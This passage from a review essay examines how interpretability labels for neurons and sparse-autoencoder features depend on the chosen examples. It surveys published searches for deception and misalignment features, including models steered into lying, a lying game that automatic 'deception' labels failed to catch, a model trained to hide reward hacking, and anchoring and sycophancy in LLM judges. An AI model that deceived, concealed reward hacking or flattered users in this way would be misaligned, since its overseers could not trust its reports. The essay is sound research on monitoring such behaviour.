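The same problem arises when no person reads the examples. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They labelled its neurons with NetDissect, an automatic method that uses images in which people have already marked the objects. NetDissect compares the area where a neuron is highly active with the area each object occupies, and labels the neuron with the object that overlaps most. It calculates overlap as the shared area divided by the total area the two cover, and counts a score above 0.04 as a match.

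Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the method twice on the same network, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from the Pascal dataset. Neuron 47 received the label "pool table" with ADE20k (a score of 0.135) and "airplane" with Pascal (0.079). Of the 123 neurons that had a match in both datasets, 60 received very different labels according to the main text, or 69 according to the fuller list in the appendix. Roughly half the labels therefore depended on the choice of images.

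Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the labels change because the neurons are polysemantic, which would mean that neuron 47 responds to both pool tables and aeroplanes. They scored both labels on both datasets. Both labels passed 0.04 on the same images for only 7 of the 69 neurons. For neuron 47, "airplane" scored 0.0 on ADE20k and "pool table" scored 0.002 on Pascal.

This check may be weaker than it looks, because the two datasets don't always use the same words. ADE20k has "plane" and "autobus" where Pascal has "airplane" and "bus", so "airplane" may have scored zero on ADE20k only because no object there has that name. In 22 of the 69 cases, the Pascal label is "airplane", "bus", "pottedplant" or "tvmonitor", and all 22 scored 0.0 on ADE20k. Some of these neurons could be polysemantic after all, which would make it less clear why their labels differ between the datasets.

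The datasets also differ in what they show. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show whole rooms. NetDissect has no beliefs about what a neuron should represent, but it can label the neuron only with objects that someone marked in the images it receives. If the right concept isn't among them, it assigns the closest one that is.

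Another method finds a direction in the network for a concept that the researcher specifies, and its results also depended on the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues used it to find directions for 32 concepts, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. The two directions for a concept had an average similarity of less than 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, even though each was good at detecting the concept in its own dataset.

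### Whether SAE features avoid the problem

Labels for BERT's neurons are likely to change with the examples shown, since neurons are often polysemantic. One might expect labels for SAE features to be more stable. If a feature responds only to the Golden Gate Bridge, its top examples should show the bridge in any corpus that mentions it.

A label can still overstate how much of its subject the feature covers. A feature whose top examples are all harmful requests may not activate on many other harmful requests. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this for a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they collected 15 texts that activated it, including ten top-activating examples. They then asked another language model to write ten similar texts, without showing it a label.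 A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

Most features did well, but some that seemed easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 features with an explanation score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) on no more than a fifth. Even a label with a high score can therefore seem to fit a text that leaves the feature inactive. Such a text is called a hard negative.

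To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 of the failed texts with the originals. These were mixed with real activating texts and texts for unrelated features, and the raters didn't know which was which. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the real activating texts, and called only one of the 62 unrelated. The failures therefore probably reflect gaps in what the features detect.

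One known cause of such gaps is that a specific feature can activate in place of a more general one, as when an "algebra" feature is active on algebra and a "math" feature is not. This may be related to the finding that larger SAEs were less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million.

These averages are reassuring about text that closely resembles the original examples, but they may be too favourable because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and features that needed a long context, together 79% of features in the largest SAEs. Imitating 15 texts from one corpus is also no substitute for testing on a second corpus, since imitations of the Quora questions about songs would have revealed nothing about dates or briefcases.

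Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels further from the original examples by changing the language. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without loss. Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma-3-27B. The test used features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose published labels described a subject rather than a language or style. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the Serbian translation.

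The features missed the Serbian version up to four times as often as an English rewording. They also missed the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, although the two contain the same words. However, Karne found evidence that many features respond to meaning across languages. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase shared 39% of their active features on average, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. The labels seem to describe something real, but they leave out the range of text in which it holds.

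Karne points out that the factor of four is an upper limit, because the selection required each feature to be active on the original English sentence, which gave English rewordings an advantage. Karne also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that responded earlier would count as a miss. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets is fairer, since neither was used to select features, and it shows a smaller effect.

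Other results suggest that this problem is much worse for some features than for others. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one SAE feature scored 0.99 on a two-class classification task with familiar data, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 on a different kind of data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) reports that some features in the model Gemma 2 track whether a question is answerable well in several domains, but that the standard way of choosing features failed to find them. A researcher may therefore label a narrow feature when a more general one exists.

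However, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, had some success using labelled features on new material. They used an SAE trained on chat conversations to find differences between groups of film descriptions whose genres they knew. A language model rated how well the labels of the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for the same, 0.5 for related and 0 for unrelated, and the average was 0.75. For harder comparisons between the outputs of different models, they first relabelled the top 200 features to reduce the effect of bad labels. This sensible precaution suggests they did not fully trust the old labels on new data.

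Research on SAEs has produced a finding similar to the one about random directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which the feature directions or the patterns of activity are restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs. People and models can apparently find good descriptions for many sets of examples, whether or not training has found meaningful features.

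The choice of examples can change what a feature's label is about. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines a feature with the automatic label "AI self-disclaimer". Two new labelers read the four texts on which the feature was most active, without seeing that label, and both described introspective reflection instead. Another set of examples came from steering the feature strongly upwards while the model answered ordinary questions about topics such as recipes and engines. Labelers who read these texts emphasised that the model applied the same framing to any topic. The original top examples were compatible with both "disclaimer" and "introspection", which could lead a reader to quite different conclusions about the model.

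An SAE's training data also affect which features exist to be labelled. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report on a small chat model, describes how SAEs trained on web text failed to give a sparse, interpretable account of a direction known to be involved in refusing requests. The proposed solution was to train a new SAE on chat data. A researcher who looked only at the SAEs trained on web text might conclude that the model had no clear feature for refusal.

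### Features that belong to one domain

A label that fails in a second corpus may still be correct for the first. A network may use a feature for one purpose in one kind of text, so "song titles, in questions on Quora" could be a true description of neuron 221. The category of dataset-level concepts allows for this. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing images that resemble the network's training data, which implies that some datasets are better guides than others. When they tried to reproduce the scene network's predictions after retraining only its last layer, they reached 75.7% accuracy on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal. ADE20k therefore seems closer to what the network learned from, which makes "pool table" a somewhat better-supported label than "airplane", although neither dataset is a close match.

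Researchers can also choose features for which the problem is less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that make a particular next word more likely, and argues that they should behave more consistently than neurons in general. The examples came from a mixed corpus, and each set of examples included text from at least two parts of that corpus. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activity in only one kind of text.

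Saying that a feature is domain-specific requires separate evidence, because people also found patterns in single corpora for random directions. If the feature represents a dataset-level concept, that concept should at least become steadily more common in the corpus as activity rises. This need not happen if the pattern comes only from a local cluster of similar examples. The label should also say where it applies. "Song titles" and "song titles in Quora questions" fit the same ten examples, but only the first predicts anything about novels, and the evidence from novels counts against it.

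The choice of examples could be important for goal labels. Suppose a feature in a customer-service model is most active when the model tries to stop someone from cancelling a subscription, and a researcher labels it "wants to keep customers". A model could have a goal that it pursues only in that setting, so the label could be right even if the feature is inactive elsewhere. But the feature might instead respond to pleading, or to the word "cancel". Testing it on novels in which characters plead with each other, and on notices about cancelled trains, would help distinguish these possibilities, whereas another thousand customer-service transcripts might not.

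## Published searches for deception, misalignment and goal features

Researchers who search a network for deception or goals have to decide what to look for before they start, and that decision affects which features they inspect and which words come to mind when they name them. In published searches, readers can find points where several labels fitted the evidence and expectation could have influenced which one the researchers chose. They can't tell whether it did, because nobody repeated the searches with labelers who expected something else.

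Some of the cases show only that a feature responds to certain inputs, while others show that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour. None shows that the model pursues what the feature's label describes.

### Labels written by inspection

For *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels. They recorded a few thousand frames of play and grouped the units in one layer into a small number of directions. For each direction, they displayed the patches of screen that activated it most strongly and wrote a label by hand. The 16 labels include "Coin", "Buzzsaw obstacle", "Long left-facing wall" and "Left end of platform or bottom/right of screen?".

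The researchers knew which objects the game contains, and most of the labels name one. This is a sensible starting point, since an agent needs to detect obstacles to finish many levels. But when Hilton and colleagues looked at each screen position separately, they found that the "coin" feature also responded strongly to a white square in the top left corner. The game displays the agent's speed there, and white means that the agent is moving right at full speed. An observer could therefore find support in this feature whether they expected the agent to seek coins or to run right.

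Looking only at a feature's strongest activations can give an incomplete picture of what it responds to. Every patch displayed for the "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature contains a buzzsaw, but the feature is often active on platforms without one.

Hilton and colleagues tested two of their labels by removing the features from the network. If v is a feature's direction, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

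P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

This removes the part of the activity that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it collided with when it failed.

| Agent | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| "Buzzsaw obstacle" removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
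| "Enemy moving left" removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

This is good evidence for both labels. Removing the "buzzsaw" feature made the agent much worse at avoiding buzzsaws and hardly affected anything else. The smaller rise in collisions with enemies moving right is plausibly because enemies can change direction. But the edited agent must still have had some other way to detect buzzsaws, because when Hilton and colleagues made them invisible, the original agent failed at them in 32.20% of levels.

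Hilton and colleagues did not report a similar test for "coin". Their evidence for that label came from the patches and from attribution, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, in this case the critic's estimate of future reward. Coins usually raised that estimate. In one frame, it rose from 95% to 98% when a curved yellow-brown shape appeared in the background, and they concluded that the network had mistaken the shape for a coin. But the shape was next to a wall, so the frame fits the label "coin beside a wall" equally well.

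Hilton and colleagues warned about this kind of ambiguity. Coins and long walls appear together at the end of a level. If the estimate should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. Attribution would make the coin look much more important in the second case, even though the total is the same.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), who described the moved-coin experiments in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it ignored the moved coin too. When they repeated the feature analysis on levels with moved coins, no feature seemed to detect coins in every context, and the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. The results of the feature analysis are less certain than the behavioural result, because the new levels came from a slightly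 different version of the game and the analysis selected new directions from those levels, so it may have missed the old coin feature. The agent's behaviour is still strong evidence against calling the coin its goal, though Hilton and colleagues had not called it that.

Hilton and colleagues also hypothesized that agents trained on more varied levels develop more interpretable features. To test this, two researchers rated features without being told how many levels each agent had trained on. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. For one trained on 100,000 levels, the figures were 91.25% and 70%. Both judged more features interpretable in the second agent, but they disagreed widely about the first. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and acknowledge that the raters could partly guess the number of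 levels from graphs of the critic's estimate, and that the team stopped collecting ratings once the trend seemed clear.

### Searching by topic

A researcher can inspect 16 directions by eye, but not millions. Templeton and colleagues therefore searched Claude 3 Sonnet for safety-relevant features by topic. They used sets of prompts about a topic and looked for features active on every prompt in the set. They often added "negative" prompts on other subjects and excluded any feature active on those. Claude models wrote the prompts for some topics, such as examples of AIs pretending to be good. Automatic labels helped the researchers quickly judge which features were worth a closer look.

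The researchers' hypothesis shaped the search from the first step, when they chose topics such as deception and power-seeking. The negative prompts removed many irrelevant features, such as those that respond to punctuation, but could only rule out alternatives that someone had thought to include. A feature for stories about betrayal would pass a search for deception unless one of the negative prompts contained such a story.

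One feature from this search is labelled "treacherous turns". In AI safety, a treacherous turn is the moment when an AI that behaved well while weak becomes strong enough to stop behaving well. The feature's published examples are more ordinary. A company changes its behaviour after buying another, online platforms add adverts once they dominate a market, and a prosecutor goes back on a promise after a confession. The label "breaking a promise once the other side is committed" would fit these examples equally well. The examples for the "influence / manipulation" feature include advice on staying on your boss's radar and the saying that the way to a man's heart is through his stomach. Both also fit the label "getting on someone's good side".

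These labels are defensible descriptions of the text, but readers familiar with AI safety may read more into them than the examples support. The examples come from text with no conversations between users and an AI assistant. They mostly describe what people do to each other, so they can't show whether the model itself does anything similar.

Steering provides stronger evidence than correlation. Templeton and colleagues set the feature labelled "secrecy or discreetness" to five times its highest observed activity, and Claude then planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user and keep a secret. Raising a feature for scam emails could make Claude write one, which its training normally prevented. Raising a feature for sycophantic praise made it flatter a user extravagantly. In each case, the change in behaviour matched the label, which is evidence that the feature helped cause the behaviour.

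However, the experiment set the feature to five times its natural maximum, so it shows what the model can be made to do but gives little evidence of how often the feature has this effect in ordinary use. Templeton and colleagues similarly raised a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, and the model produced racist abuse. They note that this doesn't mean the model would do so when operating normally.

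In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which it can't do, and it claimed to have complied. A feature labelled "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was among those active just before this answer. When the researchers raised it to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. This shows that raising the feature can change the answer, but it doesn't establish why the feature was active in the first place, or that Claude was torn about lying. The feature's top-activating examples are about people facing dilemmas, and raising a feature for hesitation might make a model less likely to claim anything confidently. Raising a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

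Templeton and colleagues were most cautious about features that were active when people asked the model about itself. They removed those that were also active on a similar question about the weather. The remaining features included ones related to robots, destructive AI, consciousness, entrapment and ghosts. Someone looking for hidden goals could easily take this list as evidence of them. The researchers point out that a feature for harmful AI may be active because the model is explaining that its training made it harmless, and that the feature's activity does not imply malicious goals.

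The researchers also calculated directions in the network without an SAE, using the same positive and negative examples. They could not interpret any of these directions from its top-activating examples, and steering with them mostly failed. This comparison favours the SAE method and shows that the safety-relevant features are more than a by-product of the prompts the researchers chose.

### Selecting by difference or effect

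Another approach is to select features by statistically comparing two kinds of text. In 2026, an independent researcher tried this on a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B that others had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide that it did so. A public dataset provided 3,573 prompts with two answers each, one that conceals this objective and one that confesses to it. The researcher ran the answers through the model, averaged the activity over each answer, and compared 65,536 SAE features between the two kinds of answer.

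To allow for the number of comparisons, the researcher used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold by the number of tests, so a feature had to reach p < 0.05/65,536, or about 0.00000076. The researcher reports that 43 features passed. One of the five listed as passing has a p-value of about 0.0000045, which is too high, so the count of 43 may be slightly wrong. These features showed no such difference on a second dataset, which was about exploiting the reward system but not about hiding the exploitation.

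The correction does not affect what to call these features. One was most active on phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed to", and the researcher described it as generic AI self-description. Another was active on openings such as "That's an excellent question", and the researcher labelled it "appreciative deflection". "Deflection" implies a purpose, and the label "polite opening" would fit the same phrases without implying one.

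The researcher presented these names as shorthand and made no causal claims. As a useful check, they also ran the same answers through the original model, which had not yet been trained to hide the objective.

| Feature | Difference in the trained model | Difference in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 ("generic AI self-description") | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 ("appreciative deflection") | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
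| 57634 (did not pass the correction) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

The original model had no such objective to hide, so any difference there must come from the wording of the answers. For "appreciative deflection", the wording accounts for about half the difference. Feature 33404 is a better candidate for a feature that the training introduced. The dataset supplied all the answers, so the analysis is evidence only that the features respond when the model reads a concealing answer. It did not measure what happens when the model decides to conceal something.

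A large difference in activity is also a poor guide to which features affect behaviour. Templeton and colleagues looked at a prompt about the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most, compared with eight of the ten features ranked highest by attribution. They describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

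Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used attribution to find the features behind unwanted behaviour in OpenAI models. Testing about two million features one at a time would have been too expensive, so they estimated each feature's effect with

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the model's activity at one token of the prompt, and ā is its average activity over many prompts. The gradient g is how quickly the loss changes as the activity changes. A higher loss means the model is less likely to produce a given answer. The value δ estimates how much the loss would rise if the feature's part of the activity returned to its average.

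Suppose, for example, that g · d is −0.5 and (a − ā) · d is 2. Then δ is 1, and if the loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, removing the feature would divide that probability by about 2.7. This estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the two levels of activity, and it can be poor if the gradient changes more than that.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing calculated δ for a bad answer and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, then subtracted one from the other. If a feature makes both answers more likely, perhaps because it represents their shared subject, its two δ values largely cancel out. They averaged the differences over many pairs and kept the 100 features with the largest averages.

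Dupre la Tour and Mossing did this for two models. Developers had trained the first on inaccurate health information, after which it also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. The second sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. To check the selected features, they steered the models, generated new answers, and had the language model GPT-5 grade them. They compared the effects with the typical range for random features. This control matters because any strong disturbance might make a model behave strangely. Many of the selected features had effects outside that range. Features selected by attribution had larger effects on average than features selected by their difference in activity.

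Dupre la Tour and Mossing began their search with misalignment, so "misalignment" was an obvious name for whatever they found. They describe many of the top features for the first model as related to misalignment, based on the output words whose directions most closely match each feature. Their examples include "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent", "hypocrisy" and "immoral". But people also use most of these words to condemn wrongdoing, so "moral condemnation" is a rival label for some of the features. Steering can show that such a feature makes bad answers more common, but not which label is better.

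The researchers were more careful in labelling the feature that ranked first in both models. Raising it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, the largest effects in either study. They called it "provocative" rather than "misalignment" after considering three kinds of evidence. The related output words were mostly dramatic and negative. GPT-5 described the top-activating examples as long political argument and emotionally charged commentary, and the steered answers as provocative, aggressive and incendiary. The label fits the steered answers better than the top-activating examples, but it describes a style without attributing an aim to the model, and it still explains how one feature could contribute to two different problems.

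### Lies without active "deception" features

If a feature labelled "deception" represents something a model uses when it deceives, the feature should be active while the model is lying. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this with a game based on the party game Secret Hitler. Each model received a prewritten transcript in which it was the secret leader of the Fascist side and would win if the other players elected it president. Just before the vote, two of those players demanded to know which side it was on. The rules included a ban on lying and a statement that nobody would enforce it.

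All 38 models lied at least once. The rates are less certain, because each model played only 2 to 30 times. Grok 3 lied in only two of its ten games. In another version, with snails and slugs in place of political parties, all six models tested lied at least once. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, so DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that their results can't show that models lie spontaneously. This matters less for a test of labels, which only requires clear examples of a model saying something false about its role.

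They first examined features in one of Google's Gemma models, using a public SAE with automatic labels. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one feature they had expected to respond, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. Its activity is hard to interpret because the game involves hidden roles and secret loyalties, and the feature might respond to those whether or not the model lies.

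They then steered more than 100 hand-picked features in Llama 3.3 70B, many chosen because their labels mentioned deception or lying. When they lowered a "deception" feature as far as the software allowed, the model still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. It also lied at both the lowest and highest settings of a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Lowering a feature for bananas, however, did stop the model from mentioning them.

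Three results were partial exceptions, two of them involving features whose labels a search for deception might overlook or misread. Raising a feature labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" made the model admit guilt in language resembling a public apology. Raising one labelled "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise wouldn't. Lowering three features together occasionally prevented the lie but also made the model much less coherent.

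Several explanations fit these results, and they have different implications for labelling.

| Explanation | What it implies | A result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The labels are wrong | The "deception" features respond to something else | They are also inactive on plain descriptions of someone lying |
| The feature is missing | The SAE has no feature for this kind of lie | An SAE trained on other text, or at another layer, has one |
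| The features represent talk about deception | The labels name a topic, not something the model does | They are active on stories about liars but not on lies that never mention lying |
| Many features share the work | No single feature controls the lie | Changing a group of features stops the lie and leaves the rest of the game intact |

The third explanation would account for the contrast with bananas. Lowering a feature for a topic should stop a model from mentioning that topic. "I am a snail" is a lie, but it doesn't mention deception, so lowering a feature for talk about deception might not prevent it. The labels of some inactive features, such as "misinformation in news contexts", also describe subjects that have little to do with the game.

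One difficulty with this explanation is that the rules of the game mention deception and lying, so a feature for the topic should be active there even if it is inactive during the model's speech. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report activity on the rules and during speech separately. They also suggest that features involved in lying may be closely tied to playing the game at all, in which case the interventions that produced incoherent answers might have succeeded, but with severe side effects.

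They describe their findings as preliminary. They had no budget for computing, lost some records when a service closed, and studied SAEs for only two families of models. The failure of 100 hand-selected features is also weak evidence about the tens of thousands that nobody steered. Still, anyone who had relied on the automatic "deception" labels to monitor these games would have missed most of the lies.

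A second experiment in *The Secret Agenda* shows how easily expectations can influence researchers' interpretations even when they distrust feature labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered an opportunity for insider trading. The overall pattern of SAE activity separated cases in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused, and they suggest that the SAE captures patterns of ethical decision-making. However, the features that differed most had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". If these labels are roughly right, the separation may reflect only whether the text contains a trade order. A test with legal trades, which the model could accept or decline without any ethical question, would help distinguish between these explanations.

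## Experiments on expectation in human judges and language models

The published feature searches did not vary the labelers' expectations, so evidence about how strongly expectation affects judgment has to come from other tasks. Researchers in psychology, biology and medicine have compared people who knew which result to expect with people who did not. More recent experiments have run similar tests on language models, which now write most feature labels.

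### Rats, matched papers and patients

Rosenthal and Fode (1963), in *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat*, gave 12 psychology students five rats each. They told half the students that their rats came from a strain bred to be good at mazes and the other half that theirs were bred to be bad at them, though the two groups of rats did not differ. The students ran each rat ten times a day for five days in a simple maze, where choosing the darker of two arms earned food. The supposedly bright rats averaged 2.32 correct choices a day, compared with 1.54 for the supposedly dull ones. The supposedly dull rats also refused to leave the starting point in 29% of runs, compared with 11% for the others.

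The students may have produced this difference by recording ambiguous runs generously when they expected success, or by handling the rats differently, so that the "bright" rats really did perform better. The refusals suggest that handling was at least part of the explanation, and the students with "bright" rats reported handling them more gently. A labeler who reads a fixed list of top-activating examples can't affect a feature in this way, because its activity is already recorded, but one who also chooses new test inputs has more influence over the result.

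Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, looked for the same problem in published research. Using text mining, they found that papers that did not mention blind methods tended to report more significant results than papers that did. They also matched 83 pairs of similar experiments in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not. The non-blind experiment reported the larger effect in 63% of pairs, and non-blind effects were about 27% larger on average. But the researchers chose whether to work blind, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways, which would also make their results less exaggerated.

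The medical evidence is stronger because some clinical trials have the same patients assessed by both blinded assessors, who don't know which treatment a patient received, and unblinded assessors, who do. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) collected 21 such trials in *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes*. For each trial, they divided the treatment's odds ratio from the unblinded assessments by its odds ratio from the blinded ones. The average result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). A value below 1 means that the unblinded assessors saw more benefit. For example, if blinded assessors found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.8, unblinded assessors would typically have found about 0.51.

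The two kinds of assessor still agreed about most patients. Hróbjartsson and colleagues concluded that disagreements about a few patients were enough to produce the bias. In a second study (2013), they looked at outcomes measured on a scale, such as the severity of a symptom. In 16 trials, unblinded assessors exaggerated the average effect by 68%, although the confidence interval ran from 14% to 230%.

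A later and much larger comparison, *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), found no convincing average difference between trials with and without blinded assessors, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include a substantial bias. It compared different trials with one another, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect that a comparison within a trial would reveal. On the other hand, researchers may use both blinded and unblinded assessors in a trial because its outcomes are unusually open to interpretation.

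Reading feature examples resembles the tasks in Hróbjartsson and colleagues' trials, since the material is fixed and the judgment is partly subjective. The labeler arguably has more freedom than a doctor, who usually chooses from a short list of outcomes. People also differ in how readily they see patterns, as the annotators of BERT's sentences did. Expectations therefore probably have some effect on human labels. The percentages from the trials don't apply to feature labeling, though, because they depend on how ambiguous the material is and how much the judges want a particular answer.

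### Language models that see an earlier judgment

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgment to move towards a value the judge has already seen, even an irrelevant one. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The typical answer was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65.

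Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether language models that grade text have the same weakness. They prepared 20 texts of moderate to good quality, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight models scored every text from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance.

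Each model judged each text under three conditions. In the first, the researchers gave it only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In the second, they added that the text was a revision. In the third, they also added the attempt number and a score presented as coming from an earlier evaluation. They had drawn this score at random from values below 4, without telling the models. They ran each combination of model, text and condition 100 times at each of four settings of output randomness, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations.

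| Model | Change in average score with the earlier evaluation | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The confidence interval for the change in score was below zero for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. However, the effect was tiny in two of the other seven, and it had no simple relationship with model size in the Llama family. It also depended on the task, with an average change of only −0.05 for code review, compared with −0.34 for factual questions, the largest of the four tasks. Ease of checking doesn't seem to explain this difference, because the answers to factual questions can also be checked.

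When Kapetanovic and colleagues looked more closely at selected models and tasks, they found that adding the block of information changed the scores markedly, while varying the earlier score within the range below 4 made comparatively little difference. Every earlier score implied that someone had rejected the text, and the models may have responded to that more than to the number itself. The third condition also added the attempt number, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier score from the effect of the rest of the block.

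A second experiment, on industry data that people had already labelled, is closer to feature labelling because the judges chose between categories. Including a wrong label in the prompt as an earlier judgment prevented 48% of error corrections but changed only 10.18% of correct judgments to the wrong label. If feature labelling worked the same way, a model that could see a mistaken "deception" label in a catalogue would often fail to correct it.

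Neither asking the model to reason step by step before scoring nor warning it to disregard the earlier evaluation reduced the total effect on scores in the case tested, though the warning improved accuracy somewhat in the industry experiment. Kapetanovic and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which making models aware of their biases worked well, so the result may depend on the task and the model. The eight models are also older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, which nobody has tested in this way.

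Suggestions about who wrote a text can also affect how it is judged. In an experiment by Germani and Spitale, which Kapetanovic and colleagues cite, agreement fell from 95% to 15% when researchers attributed identical text to different sources. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people all shifted their estimates after seeing a high or low number. It also notes that such biases can differ in size between models and people, so human studies are a poor guide to how strongly a given model will react.

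Language models can also be sycophantic, adapting their answers to what the user seems to believe or want. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that a user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could lower a model's accuracy by up to 27%. The models also commented more favourably on writing when the user claimed to like it. The study tested early chat models, but a researcher who tells a labelling model that a feature probably represents deception is making the same kind of suggestion, and the model has less to check it against than it would with a factual question.

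A labeler may still benefit from seeing an earlier judgment. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate their own when individual ratings are noisy. The scores in their experiment were random, so any movement towards them was a mistake, but a hint about a real feature may come from someone with good evidence.

### What labelers are told to write

Instructions can also give a labeler expectations, even if nobody mentions a suspected goal. For example, a cautious labeler would label the earlier feature that is active on the word "secretly" as "the word 'secretly'", while a labeler with more ambitious instructions might write "concealment" or "deceptive intent".

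*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) prompts the labelling model to infer the "concept, behavior, pattern, or output tendency" that a feature represents. The model must give a phrase, preferably of two to six words, and rate its confidence, so it can express some doubt. The prompt also bans labels of the form "xxx words" or "xxx-related", and descriptions such as "activates on nouns". These rules are presumably meant to prevent vague labels, and they may well do so. But for the "secretly" feature, they would discourage an accurate label such as "secrecy words" and encourage "secrecy" or something more abstract.

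The same prompt also instructs the model to consider what type of feature the layer's depth suggests. The researchers supplied this expectation on purpose, and it may improve individual labels if features at different depths differ in type. It would be a problem if someone later used the labels as evidence of that difference, because the labels would partly repeat what the model was told.

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) give their labelling model less room to express doubt in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, a study of how a language model changes when developers train it to work with images. The labelling model sees up to five top-activating samples and has to complete the sentence "this neuron activates for ..." with one short description. Its instructions require it to be specific and include the words "no hedging". If two labels fit the samples equally well, the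 model has to choose one, and the finished label doesn't show that another fit just as well.

However, the opening words of the sentence give some protection against goal labels, because they lead into a description of what activates the feature, not of its purpose. "This neuron activates for the word 'secretly'" is a more natural sentence than "this neuron activates for wanting to deceive the user". The prompt also doesn't mention spatial relations, the subject of the study. The expectation that features would concern spatial relations entered earlier, when Naghashyar and colleagues selected features that were more active on questions containing words such as "left" and "behind", and took some of the samples from sets of spatial questions. They then filtered out features that seemed to respond only to the wording of the questions.

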